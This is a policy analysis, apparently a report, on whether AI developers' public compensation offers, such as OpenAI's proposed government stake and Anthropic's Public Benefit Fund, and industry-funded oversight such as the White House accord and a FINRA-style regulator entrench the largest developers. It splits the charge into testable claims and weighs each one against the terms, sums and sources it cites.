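# Do Compensation Funds and Industry-Funded Oversight Entrench the Largest AI Developers?

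## The charge, and what would have to be true for it to hold

The *FT* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI has discussed giving the United States government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI suggested that other American AI companies give similar stakes.

Critics see offers of this kind as one side of a legitimacy bargain, explicit or tacit, in which firms pay or accept rules and the public or the government accepts their position in return. Sometimes a participant describes the bargain openly. Axios' *Trump* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying in June that Americans could benefit from the success of AI and that "by doing that, they're gonna like it better". The *FT* reported that OpenAI wanted to clear "political obstacles", though that is the newspaper's account of the motive and not the company's.

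The dominant developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models and earn most of the revenue from them. At the end of 2026 these are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Plans for public stakes, including OpenAI's own, often include Meta as well. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake* reports that when OpenAI's offer became public, Meta, Google and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. The dominant developers' rivals include smaller American companies, Chinese developers, and anyone who builds on open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them.

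The charge concerns three instruments. Compensation schemes give the public a share of the gains, for instance through a public wealth fund, a publicly managed pool of assets whose returns go to citizens or public purposes. Displacement funds set money aside for people who lose work or income because of AI. Compliance regimes are the tests, audits, reports and approvals that a developer must complete, by law or by agreement. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) touches on all three by proposing a public wealth fund, cash and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set level, and audits for a narrow group of highly capable models. The second proposal is for public programs and does not commit OpenAI to pay into a fund. Anthropic has argued for capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens (Axios,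 *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

### Four claims inside one charge

The critics make different accusations. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that some regard OpenAI's April ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", or having hardly any rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, fears nearly the opposite, a blend of "federal cartelization and tight regulation". Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* makes both complaints: the large companies spend millions on lobbying to avoid legislation, and the audits OpenAI recommends could become a "regulatory moat" that only rich incumbents can cross.

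A company could do both, by fighting the rules that bind it and backing those that bind others more. But the two accusations lead to different predictions. If the companies buy their way out of regulation, newcomers may find it easier to enter as well. If they buy heavy regulation, newcomers may stay out while the companies inside become more careful. The charge therefore needs splitting into claims that one can check separately:

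1. The firms give something of value.
2. Public or political resistance to them falls *because* they give it.
3. Rivals become less able to enter the market or catch up.
4. Oversight weakens, or decisions about safety pass to fewer hands.

Claim 1 was still unsettled for the share offer in the summer of 2026, though it looks like the easiest claim to establish. Nobody had published details of the Trump administration's talks with the companies as of July, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), and Axios thought a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The sums per person are also modest. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would take 50 percent of the larger AI companies' shares for a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American a dividend of $1,000 a year. On the same assumptions, 5 percent of the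 same companies would pay each person about $100 a year, and 5 percent of OpenAI alone about $6. An offer that no one ever honors might still soften public opinion. Claim 1 would then fail, and the public would be worse off than the critics say, because it would have given up its resistance and received nothing in return.

Claim 2 is causal, and the effect could come through voters or officials. Voters may mind the companies less if they own a piece of them. As for officials, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concludes that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. OpenAI's offer surfaced while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, so the conflict of interest would have been immediate.

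Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* says a 5 percent stake could be a bargain price for insurance against regulation. It points to Norway, which put its petroleum revenue into a huge public fund and still issues licenses for oil and gas in the Arctic. The comparison is suggestive at best. Norway's fund holds shares in thousands of companies around the world, and the country had an interest in its own oil before it had a fund. The American government already takes a cut of corporate profits through tax. A donated stake would add an interest in *particular* companies, whereas a profits tax gives the state an interest in their competitors as well. A fund with diversified holdings, which is what OpenAI described in April, would have less of this problem than one made up mostly of OpenAI shares.

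Claim 3 concerns entrenchment, meaning a lasting fall in the chance that rivals displace the leading firms, beyond what the leaders' products alone would earn them. A company that stays on top by building better models is not entrenched in this sense. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that federal stakes in an industry's most dominant firms, which would be a first, could protect incumbents and the well connected. David Sherman of io.net, a decentralized cloud network, told Axios that a stake would amount to a government stamp of approval for one company while others could not get affordable access to AI or chips. But high prices and chip queues existed without any government stake, so his complaint does not yet show that a stake would make entry harder. The more familiar mechanism is raising rivals' costs, where a firm gains because a measure burdens its competitors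 more than itself. An audit with a fixed price could do that, but it is less obvious that a levy of the same percentage on every firm would.

Claim 4 has two parts, and either could be true without the other. A government could supervise three companies closely, in which case a few developers would make the safety decisions under strong oversight. It could also drop its rules for everyone, leaving many developers to make those decisions with hardly any oversight.

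Each claim needs its own evidence. If the companies paid, the public liked them better for it, and smaller developers competed exactly as before, the result would be a legitimacy bargain, and possibly a good one.

### Capture, consultation and intent

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry that lawmakers wanted to restrain. In 1971, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. The usual explanation is that a clause worth millions to one company may cost each voter a few cents, so only the company has enough at stake to send people to the hearing.

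*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives two further reasons to expect the problem in AI. Agencies struggle to hire people who understand the technology, and even good technical staff do not know how companies use their systems from day to day. Officials therefore ask the companies. The companies tend to recommend as best practice whatever they already do, and a competitor with a different design or less money then struggles to comply.

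Capture requires more than firms asking for the rules they want. In ordinary consultation, officials hear from the firms along with everybody else and can still write a rule the firms dislike. Under capture, the rule favors the firms more than it would if equally well-informed officials had no reason to please them. That is hard to observe, and some writers use a wider definition. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) includes dominance in ideas and values, and counts technology executives' testimony to Congress as an example. Such influence surely exists, but the wider the definition, the harder it is to name a case that would not count. A regulator who agrees with OpenAI about some danger may have absorbed the company's outlook, or may have looked at the same evidence and reached the same view.

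This can happen without anyone intending it. Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A real-estate developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and legislators rushed the act through to head it off, relying partly on wording and advice from lobbyists and industry insiders. In its own impact assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Yet Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith. The companies defended their business models, and the legislators wanted to avoid accidentally wrecking an industry.

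An impact assessment is a forecast, and Dickinson, who argues against technology-specific laws in general, has reasons to interpret the episode unfavorably. Still, the same logic applies to AI. A chief executive who sincerely wants outside auditors to test dangerous models may end up with a rule that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, while a cynical one may hand over shares for publicity without harming competition. Motive matters in deciding how far to trust the next promise, but it does not settle claims 2, 3 or 4.

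### Compared with what?

Whether the big companies came out ahead in California also depends on whether the alternative to the act was no privacy law or the ballot initiative. The act probably put small firms at a disadvantage compared with having no privacy law, but it was milder than the initiative, which the legislature could not have amended once voters had passed it.

The economist Harold Demsetz coined the term "nirvana fallacy" for the mistake of comparing an imperfect arrangement with an ideal one rather than an achievable one. Dickinson uses the idea to argue against hasty new statutes. It applies just as well to critics who compare a 5 percent gift with a generous tax that Congress has not passed, and to defenders who compare the gift with nothing without asking whether that was the likely alternative.

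One of three realistic baselines is no payment. Compared with that, any transfer leaves the public richer, and the question is whether the harm from the government's new interest in the companies outweighs the benefit of the money.

A compulsory tax is a more demanding comparison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, the Sanders bill would make a one-time transfer of half of each covered company's equity, along with votes and board seats. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent of market value, payable in shares, on companies above a certain size. Such a tax would match the one-off gift in about two years.

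Suppose a gift of 5 percent lowers the chance that Congress passes a 50 percent levy. The levy would bring in ten times as much, so the public loses on average if the gift lowers that chance by more than ten percentage points. If the levy had only a 3 percent chance to begin with, the gift can't lower it that far, and the public gains on average. This calculation assumes that the companies would be worth the same either way, which favors the levy, and it leaves out effects on rivals and safety. Much of the disagreement over whether the offer is a bribe comes from different guesses about how likely the levy was to pass.

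Compulsion would not remove the other objections. A government with a 50 percent stake in these companies would have ten times the financial interest in them of one with a 5 percent stake. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that the bill would cover AI and robotics firms with gross receipts above $200 million, so it would probably reach well beyond the leaders. However, the fund's commissioners would have a duty to promote public safety and fair competition, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, and would have the votes to act on it.

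The baseline for compliance regimes is usually a rule that officials write without the firms. Such a rule might be stricter, but it might also be clumsier because officials lack relevant knowledge, as Dickinson argues. A clumsy rule can hurt small developers more than a captured rule does.

### The opposite reading

The offers also have a simpler justification. Firms that cause harm should pay for it, and firms that create the most risk should face the most regulation. If AI developers put people out of work, they owe a displacement fund, even if paying for it also makes them better liked. Sanders goes further and argues that the public has a claim to part of the wealth whether or not anyone loses a job, because AI companies built their models on the collective work of the nation's and the world's creators. On that view, the objection to 5 percent is that it is too little, rather than that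 it is a bribe.

OpenAI wrote in April that governments should regulate "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture" but to protect children, reduce national security risks and encourage innovation. This denial is weak evidence, since a company would write it whether or not the charge were true. Gardels thinks suspicion of the industry's motives is warranted, but he takes the proposals seriously because politicians have produced nothing as comprehensive. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) likewise argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

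The defenders' case is strongest on compliance. OpenAI's list would limit audits before and after release to a narrow set of models that pose national security risks. If only the dominant developers train such models, only they pay for the audits, and the rule raises nobody else's costs. The effect on competition depends on the coverage threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. A small developer below the threshold is exempt. But a developer that hopes to displace OpenAI has to train a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so it will have to cross the threshold at some point, probably with much less money than the companies already above it. Defenders can answer that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. That seems right, and it means that some loss of competition may be worth accepting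 for the sake of safety. The size of that loss and the amount of safety gained are factual questions.

A payment meant as compensation should grow with the harm. A block of shares grows with the company's value instead, so it is worth most when the company does well and little if the company fails after people have already lost their jobs to its products. Support that starts when job losses pass a set level fits the idea of compensation much better. The terms would also show a bargain if a firm made its payment conditional on lighter rules or on its competitors paying too.

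### What the evidence can settle

Company and policy documents show what a firm offered and on what terms, which is relevant to claim 1, but not what effect the offer had. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a payment or a rule protects existing firms, but not whether the AI industry meets them. Natural experiments, where a rule applied to some firms or places and not others, come closest to testing claim 3, though the industries studied have costs very unlike those of training a frontier model. Cost estimates quantify the burden but depend on guesses about how regulators will apply the rules.

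Historical cases let researchers follow a settlement for decades, but people remember the striking ones, and no one can rerun a case without the payment. Surveys and experiments are the best test of the part of claim 2 about the public, at least for what respondents say when asked, though legislators may react differently. Lobbying records show which bills the companies supported or fought, but seldom whether the lobbying decided the outcome. Formal models of competition and safety help with claim 4 only as far as their assumptions hold, and incident records depend on what developers choose to disclose.

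## Company documents: money and shares offered to the public

The chipmaker AMD and Anthropic set detailed terms for AMD's investment in Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that AMD would buy up to $5 billion of stock as deliveries of its chips reached certain milestones, and that the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts toward the total. The AI developers' offers to the public are much vaguer. They usually contain a sum or a percentage but seldom a date, and few give an outsider the right to demand payment. Because a promise that the giver can withdraw is worth less than its face value, the terms matter at least as much as the headline figures in judging claim 1, that the firms give something of value.

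### OpenAI's paper and its share offer

OpenAI proposed its public wealth fund in April, in a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and a national manager would invest it in AI developers and other businesses. Citizens would receive the returns directly, including, in wording Gardels quotes, people "not invested in financial markets". OpenAI did not specify how much the companies would pay in, or when. It also recommended shifting taxes from wages to corporate income, capital gains and automated labor, which could eventually cost OpenAI a lot if Congress agreed.

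On the web page introducing its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Its own commitments in April were small: research grants and fellowships of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a place in Washington to hold discussions. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value because it only has to run the models, and recipients spend them on its product. By June 9, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing candidates for grants.

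One recommendation, faster development of the electricity grid, would plainly help OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of power (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). But its competitors need power too, and OpenAI did not make the wealth fund depend on the grid. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats the whole paper as advertising and notes that it came out while OpenAI faced growing competition and pressure from an upcoming stock market listing. Salvaggio may well be right about the motive, but the paper committed OpenAI to so little that it hardly counts as an offer in the contractual sense.

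The share offer that became public in July is more definite because it specifies a 5 percent stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and linked them to rising political pressure. Altman's stated reason is that a financial stake for the public is the best way to share the gains from AI. Almost everything else is undecided, including whether the shares would carry votes, whether the government would have to hold them for decades or could sell them within a year, and whether the returns would go to citizens or into the general budget. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reported that the companies had still not resolved who would decide on the beneficiaries or how transparent the schemes would be.

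OpenAI's suggestion that other AI companies give similar stakes could be the most important term of its offer. No published document shows that OpenAI insists on it. If it is a condition, the offer may never take effect, because the other large developers had shown no sign of joining when the plan became public. It would also be the only part of the deal that applies to competitors. If it is only a suggestion, the government could accept OpenAI's shares without waiting for other companies, subject to whatever Congress has to approve.

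A large block of OpenAI already serves a public purpose, at least on paper. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held about 26 percent of it after a restructuring in 2025, and this year the foundation committed $1 billion to build up its grantmaking. The proposed gift to the government is much smaller than the foundation's stake. But the foundation's directors decide how to use its money, whereas voters could at least replace the politicians in charge of a public stake.

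### Smaller sums with firmer terms

Anthropic's cash commitments are far smaller than these share offers, but some are easier to rely on. In June it announced Claude Corps, a fellowship program with a reported budget of $150 million. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic pays the fellows and gives at least 400 host organizations a $10,000 grant each, plus free credits for its model Claude. The grants come to at least $4 million, so most of the budget presumably goes to the fellows. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, presented the program as one that others, public or private, could learn from and build on.

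A host organization knows what it will get from Claude Corps, while citizens don't know what they would get from the share offers. The program pays its fellows, but it also teaches nonprofits to use Anthropic's product, so part of the budget is marketing that the company might have paid for anyway.

Anthropic has also committed $200 million to work on AI's economic effects. The company speaks of "studying and addressing" the problem, while Pollard and Grantham-Philips mention only study. The difference matters to people who lose their jobs, because research grants go to researchers rather than to them. Retraining, which the nonprofit RAISE US works on, would help displaced workers more directly, but only if there are jobs to retrain for.

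The March 2026 pledge by OpenAI and several large technology companies to cover the power costs of their data centers comes closest to ordinary compensation. A company's bill rises with the burden it puts on the grid, and the households that would otherwise have paid higher electricity prices benefit. State utility commissions, which set electricity rates in most of the country, could enforce the pledge by writing it into what data centers pay. The companies also gain if fewer towns object to new data centers, but they do so as one would want a polluter to, by removing the cause of the objection.

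### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic made its largest offer on October 18, a month before its shares began trading. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. It says its board can add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

The second part could be worth more than the first. If Anthropic's value rose by half and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund would own 7 percent of a larger company, and its holding would have more than doubled in value. Whether Anthropic has reached the first step depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May, the company had passed the first step by the time it went public, but if it is the price at the listing, the first step is well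 above $2 trillion. In either case the board has discretion, so Anthropic is not obliged to make the increase.

Anthropic already does some work that benefits the public within the company, such as safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, reasoning that this work also has commercial value. The fund is for efforts that may have no commercial value. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations", and gives labor market disruption as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches. If the fund paid people who had lost work because of AI, it would become a displacement fund.

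The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic gives flexibility as its reason, and Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a conventional charity could not. But an LLC doesn't have to distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment, as a private foundation does, and it has to disclose less. Anthropic could therefore hold the shares for many years and give nothing away without breaking any payout rule. Mittendorf called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act.

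Accounting practice supports his view. When a subsidiary holds its parent's stock, accountants usually treat those shares like ones the parent has bought back. The shares are still within the group, and the other stockholders give up nothing until the fund sells them or gives them away. Anthropic must wait until the shares reach a public charity to claim a tax deduction, so a tax break does not explain the choice, and the wish to keep control explains it better.

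*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, still described the 5 percent as a pledge on November 13, so it is unclear whether stockholders had voted by then. Either way, the condition has since become much weaker. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. If the fund needs only an ordinary majority, the founders can approve or block it without anyone else's support.

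The founders have less power over the board, which decides on the extra 2 percent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. This is a safeguard against a board that thinks only of the share price, but it doesn't give the public a voice because, as Zinner points out, the existing trustees appoint the new ones.

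Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of trying "to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". He is right that Anthropic still holds control, but disclosure could improve. Anthropic promised in October to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and a listed company has to report more than a private one.

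Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was friendlier. He welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge, and warned against the "arrogance" of technology barons who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give. He would like the money to go to effective existing nonprofits. That would also address some of Marcus's complaint, because a nonprofit that has received the shares, or the money from selling them, no longer depends on Anthropic's goodwill for that gift, though it may still hope for another.

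Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly for the company. For the fund, that would be when the shares leave the LLC. Until then the fund costs Anthropic very little, and it's too early to count it as evidence for claim 1.

### What 5 percent would mean per person

The sums look much smaller when divided among about 342 million US residents. The table uses an annual payout of 4 percent of a fund's value, which is a generous assumption for an LLC with no minimum payout.

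| Holding | Value | One-off sum per resident | Yearly payment at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $256 | $10 |
| Both | $130.1 billion | $380 | $15 |
| Sanders bill, by his office's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $819 |

Sanders's promised $1,000 dividend implies a payout of nearly 5 percent, slightly more than the table assumes. At either rate, the voluntary stakes would pay too little to make much difference to anyone's finances. If a stake paying $5 a year made voters friendlier to OpenAI, the reason would have to be the symbolism of ownership or the hope that the shares would rise.

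These valuations are uncertain. Private investors set OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and Fortune (2026) reported talk in June that its shares were less in demand on the secondary market, where early holders sell to other investors. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion is its value after the first day of trading. The shares closed about 8 percent lower the next day, at $88.91, which cut the value of a 5 percent stake by about $7 billion, or about twenty times the combined budget of Claude Corps and the research fund.

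Dilution may also have reduced the fund's stake. Anthropic itself sold most of the 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, at $83 each, and sold another $26 billion of stock privately (Anthropic 2026). The new shares make up roughly 8 percent of the company. If the pledge means 5 percent of the shares that existed in October, the fund's stake is now closer to 4.6 percent.

Dividing by the whole population is also a strange way to judge the fund, because it may not pay everyone. Anthropic's 5 percent would yield $3.5 billion a year at a 4 percent payout. That would give 100,000 people who had lost their jobs $35,000 each a year, which could replace a good part of a salary, but five million people would get only $700 each. The fund could therefore support people through a small wave of job losses, but not through the upheaval Anthropic's leaders have warned about, unless its value grew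 along with the damage. Daniela Amodei has also spoken of sharing prosperity with everyone around the world. Dividing the entire 5 percent among them would give each person a one-time payment of about $10.50.

Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will serve the public good in some way. Most of that must come from outside the fund, and a large part probably comes from the seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. These are personal promises, and the founders will choose the causes. The pledges may be worth several times as much as the fund, but the public has even less say over them.

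### Taxes, contracts and compulsory shares

Some earlier proposals tried to stop companies from revoking their promises. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", a contract that AI developers would sign voluntarily, binding them to give away part of any extraordinary future profits. Developers would sign before anyone knew which company would make those profits. At that stage the promise costs little, because each company has only a small chance of ever having to pay. A company already making such profits would have strong reason to refuse to sign.

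In the illustrative schedule by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company pays nothing until its yearly profits exceed 0.1 percent of gross world product, now around $120 billion. The rate on profits above that level rises in steps to 50 percent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would owe anything today under such a schedule. Anthropic's pledge has the advantage of starting now, and it covers the likely case in which AI makes the company very rich without making it a noticeable fraction of the world economy. But under the windfall clause, somebody could sue to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledged that a company might sign partly to improve its relations with governments and the public. The legitimacy bargain was therefore part of the idea years before the current offers, and they saw it as a way to get companies to agree to something good.

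In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, floated a tax of about 3 percent on the revenue that companies earn when people use their models, with the government redistributing the money. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would owe $1.5 billion a year, or a little over $4 per US resident. That is close to what the government could pay out from 5 percent of OpenAI, but the tax would be due every year, whatever the stock market did and even if the company made a loss. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei also told billionaires that they should support a well-designed tax on AI fortunes because otherwise they would get a badly designed one. He was offering them a legitimacy bargain, but one based on a tax, which the companies could not withdraw once Congress had passed it.

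The Sanders bill goes furthest because the companies could not cancel the transfer of half their shares. But its promised dividend depends heavily on how many companies it covers. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would be worth about $1.3 trillion at the values in the table, less than a fifth of the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expects. The rest would have to come from other technology companies, which would fight the bill. If the bill covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, a 4 percent payout would give each resident about $150 a year, ten times what the voluntary stakes would yield but far less than the promised $1,000.

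All these schemes leave the dominant developers in place and differ over how to divide the proceeds. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue instead for public AI, meaning models that public institutions build and run. These would give citizens an alternative to corporate models, which no dividend does. Public AI would cost money every year and might lag behind the best commercial models, and a government that controls a widely used model creates dangers of its own. But public AI is meant to reduce entrenchment, which a payment at best leaves unchanged. A government could combine the two by selling donated shares to pay for a public model, which would also end its financial interest in the donor's success.

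### What the companies ask for in return

None of the published terms makes the money conditional on lighter regulation or on protection from competitors. This is more informative for some offers than for others.

Anthropic's fund has two known conditions, the stockholders' approval and the board's discretion over the extra shares. Both are internal to the company, and the government doesn't have to sign anything. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, though this doesn't restrict its other money. Any bargain would have to be tacit, with Anthropic hoping for goodwill but having no guarantee of it.

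Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, connected the announcement with the company's coming stock market listing and with increasingly negative public reactions to AI. The timing fits a public relations campaign and ordinary disclosure to investors about equally well. A company that planned to give away 5 percent or more of its shares had to tell investors at some point, and the honest time to do so was before the sale. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, said that the announcement helped investors "know what they're buying". The day after the announcement, Elon Musk promised to donate some of his SpaceX shares, which at least suggests that the companies' leaders watch each other's gifts.

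The absence of a demand means much less for OpenAI's share offer, since nobody has published the terms. Officials also have to negotiate the offer with OpenAI, and the two sides can discuss release dates, audits or data centers in the same meeting without writing any of it into the share agreement. Publishing the full agreement would help, but it would not rule out an unwritten favor.

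## Policy documents: oversight that the large developers would fund or help write

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public, unlike the terms of OpenAI's share offer. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) It is one page long, plus a page of signatures. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, one of the six companies, pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. For claim 3, that rivals become less able to compete, who drafted the accord matters less than whether its promises bind anyone besides the six companies.

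### The White House Accord

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

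The auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve weak controls that work as designed. Under that wording, the auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

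On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees have the softest deadline, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

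Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain business if the government required accreditation, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

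The accord gives nobody the power to block a release, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

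A president's anger is a real threat to developers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) reports that earlier in the year the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. So the government can stop a release, but this power lies outside the accord and follows no published test. This may favor companies with good access to the White House, whatever their models are like.

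The accord does not currently raise any rival's costs, because a start-up, a Chinese laboratory or a company that builds on open-weight models has no obligations under it. The signatories had little to change, since they already followed several of the practices, as Deutscher noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). Any effect on competition will come later. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happened, a start-up whose board consists of founders and investors would have to recruit independent directors to form the required committee, whereas large companies already have them.

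Customers could produce the same result without a law by refusing to buy from developers that have no audit report. Desai wants requirements that match the risk, because an audit too expensive for smaller companies would leave part of the market unchecked.

It is unclear whether the accord spared the companies stricter regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to an alarming run of safety failures. But Trump opposed AI legislation before the companies signed, and Congress was at an impasse, so the accord may have given officials a more respectable reason for doing what they would have done anyway. The participants also disagree about what they agreed to. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the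 companies as having accepted responsibility for safety. Claim 2 will look stronger if officials start citing the accord as a reason to reject a bill.

### A brokerage regulator for AI

Some of the developers want more than a voluntary accord. Their preferred model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, meaning a body that regulates the industry that funds it, usually under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Brokers have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

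In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a similar body for AI. Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June, calling its version a "FARO". On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. The proposal went from a law journal's website to the White House in under three months, with one of the dominant developers among its main supporters.

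Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe the review Google wants. A developer would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to release a model in the United States. Google and Hassabis also want the rules to cover foreign models.

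A month's wait does not clearly favor either OpenAI or a newcomer. OpenAI would lose a month of sales on each new model, and it releases models often. A newcomer with one product and little cash might find the wait harder to survive. It would also have to show its unreleased model to a body that its largest competitors fund, and would want to know exactly who could see the results.

The change from voluntary to compulsory review matters more for entrenchment. Developers that join in the voluntary phase help write the tests that everyone later has to pass. Thomas presents this as a reason to take part early, because those developers would gain a "first-mover advantage in setting norms" that is likely to last once the body becomes official. A critic could quote the same sentence as an admission that the proposal would entrench those who join first. Smaller developers could also join early,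 but they have fewer engineers to spare for committees.

Thomas reviewed the published plans in July and found none that specified who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules or disputed a finding. Nguyen and colleagues add that it is still open whether the body would have guaranteed access to the models or would depend on each company's permission. Needing permission would give the body a reason to be lenient with the companies it evaluates.

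### Who would have a vote

Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate who does not write for a developer, offers the most complete design. Membership would at first be mandatory for any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models on the market reach. Members would elect some of the board, and independent governors, who have no significant business ties to a member, would outnumber the industry's governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

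A new governor would need majority support from both groups. This would keep the companies from filling the board with friendly academics, but it would also let them reject anyone they found too hostile. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but not appoint one.

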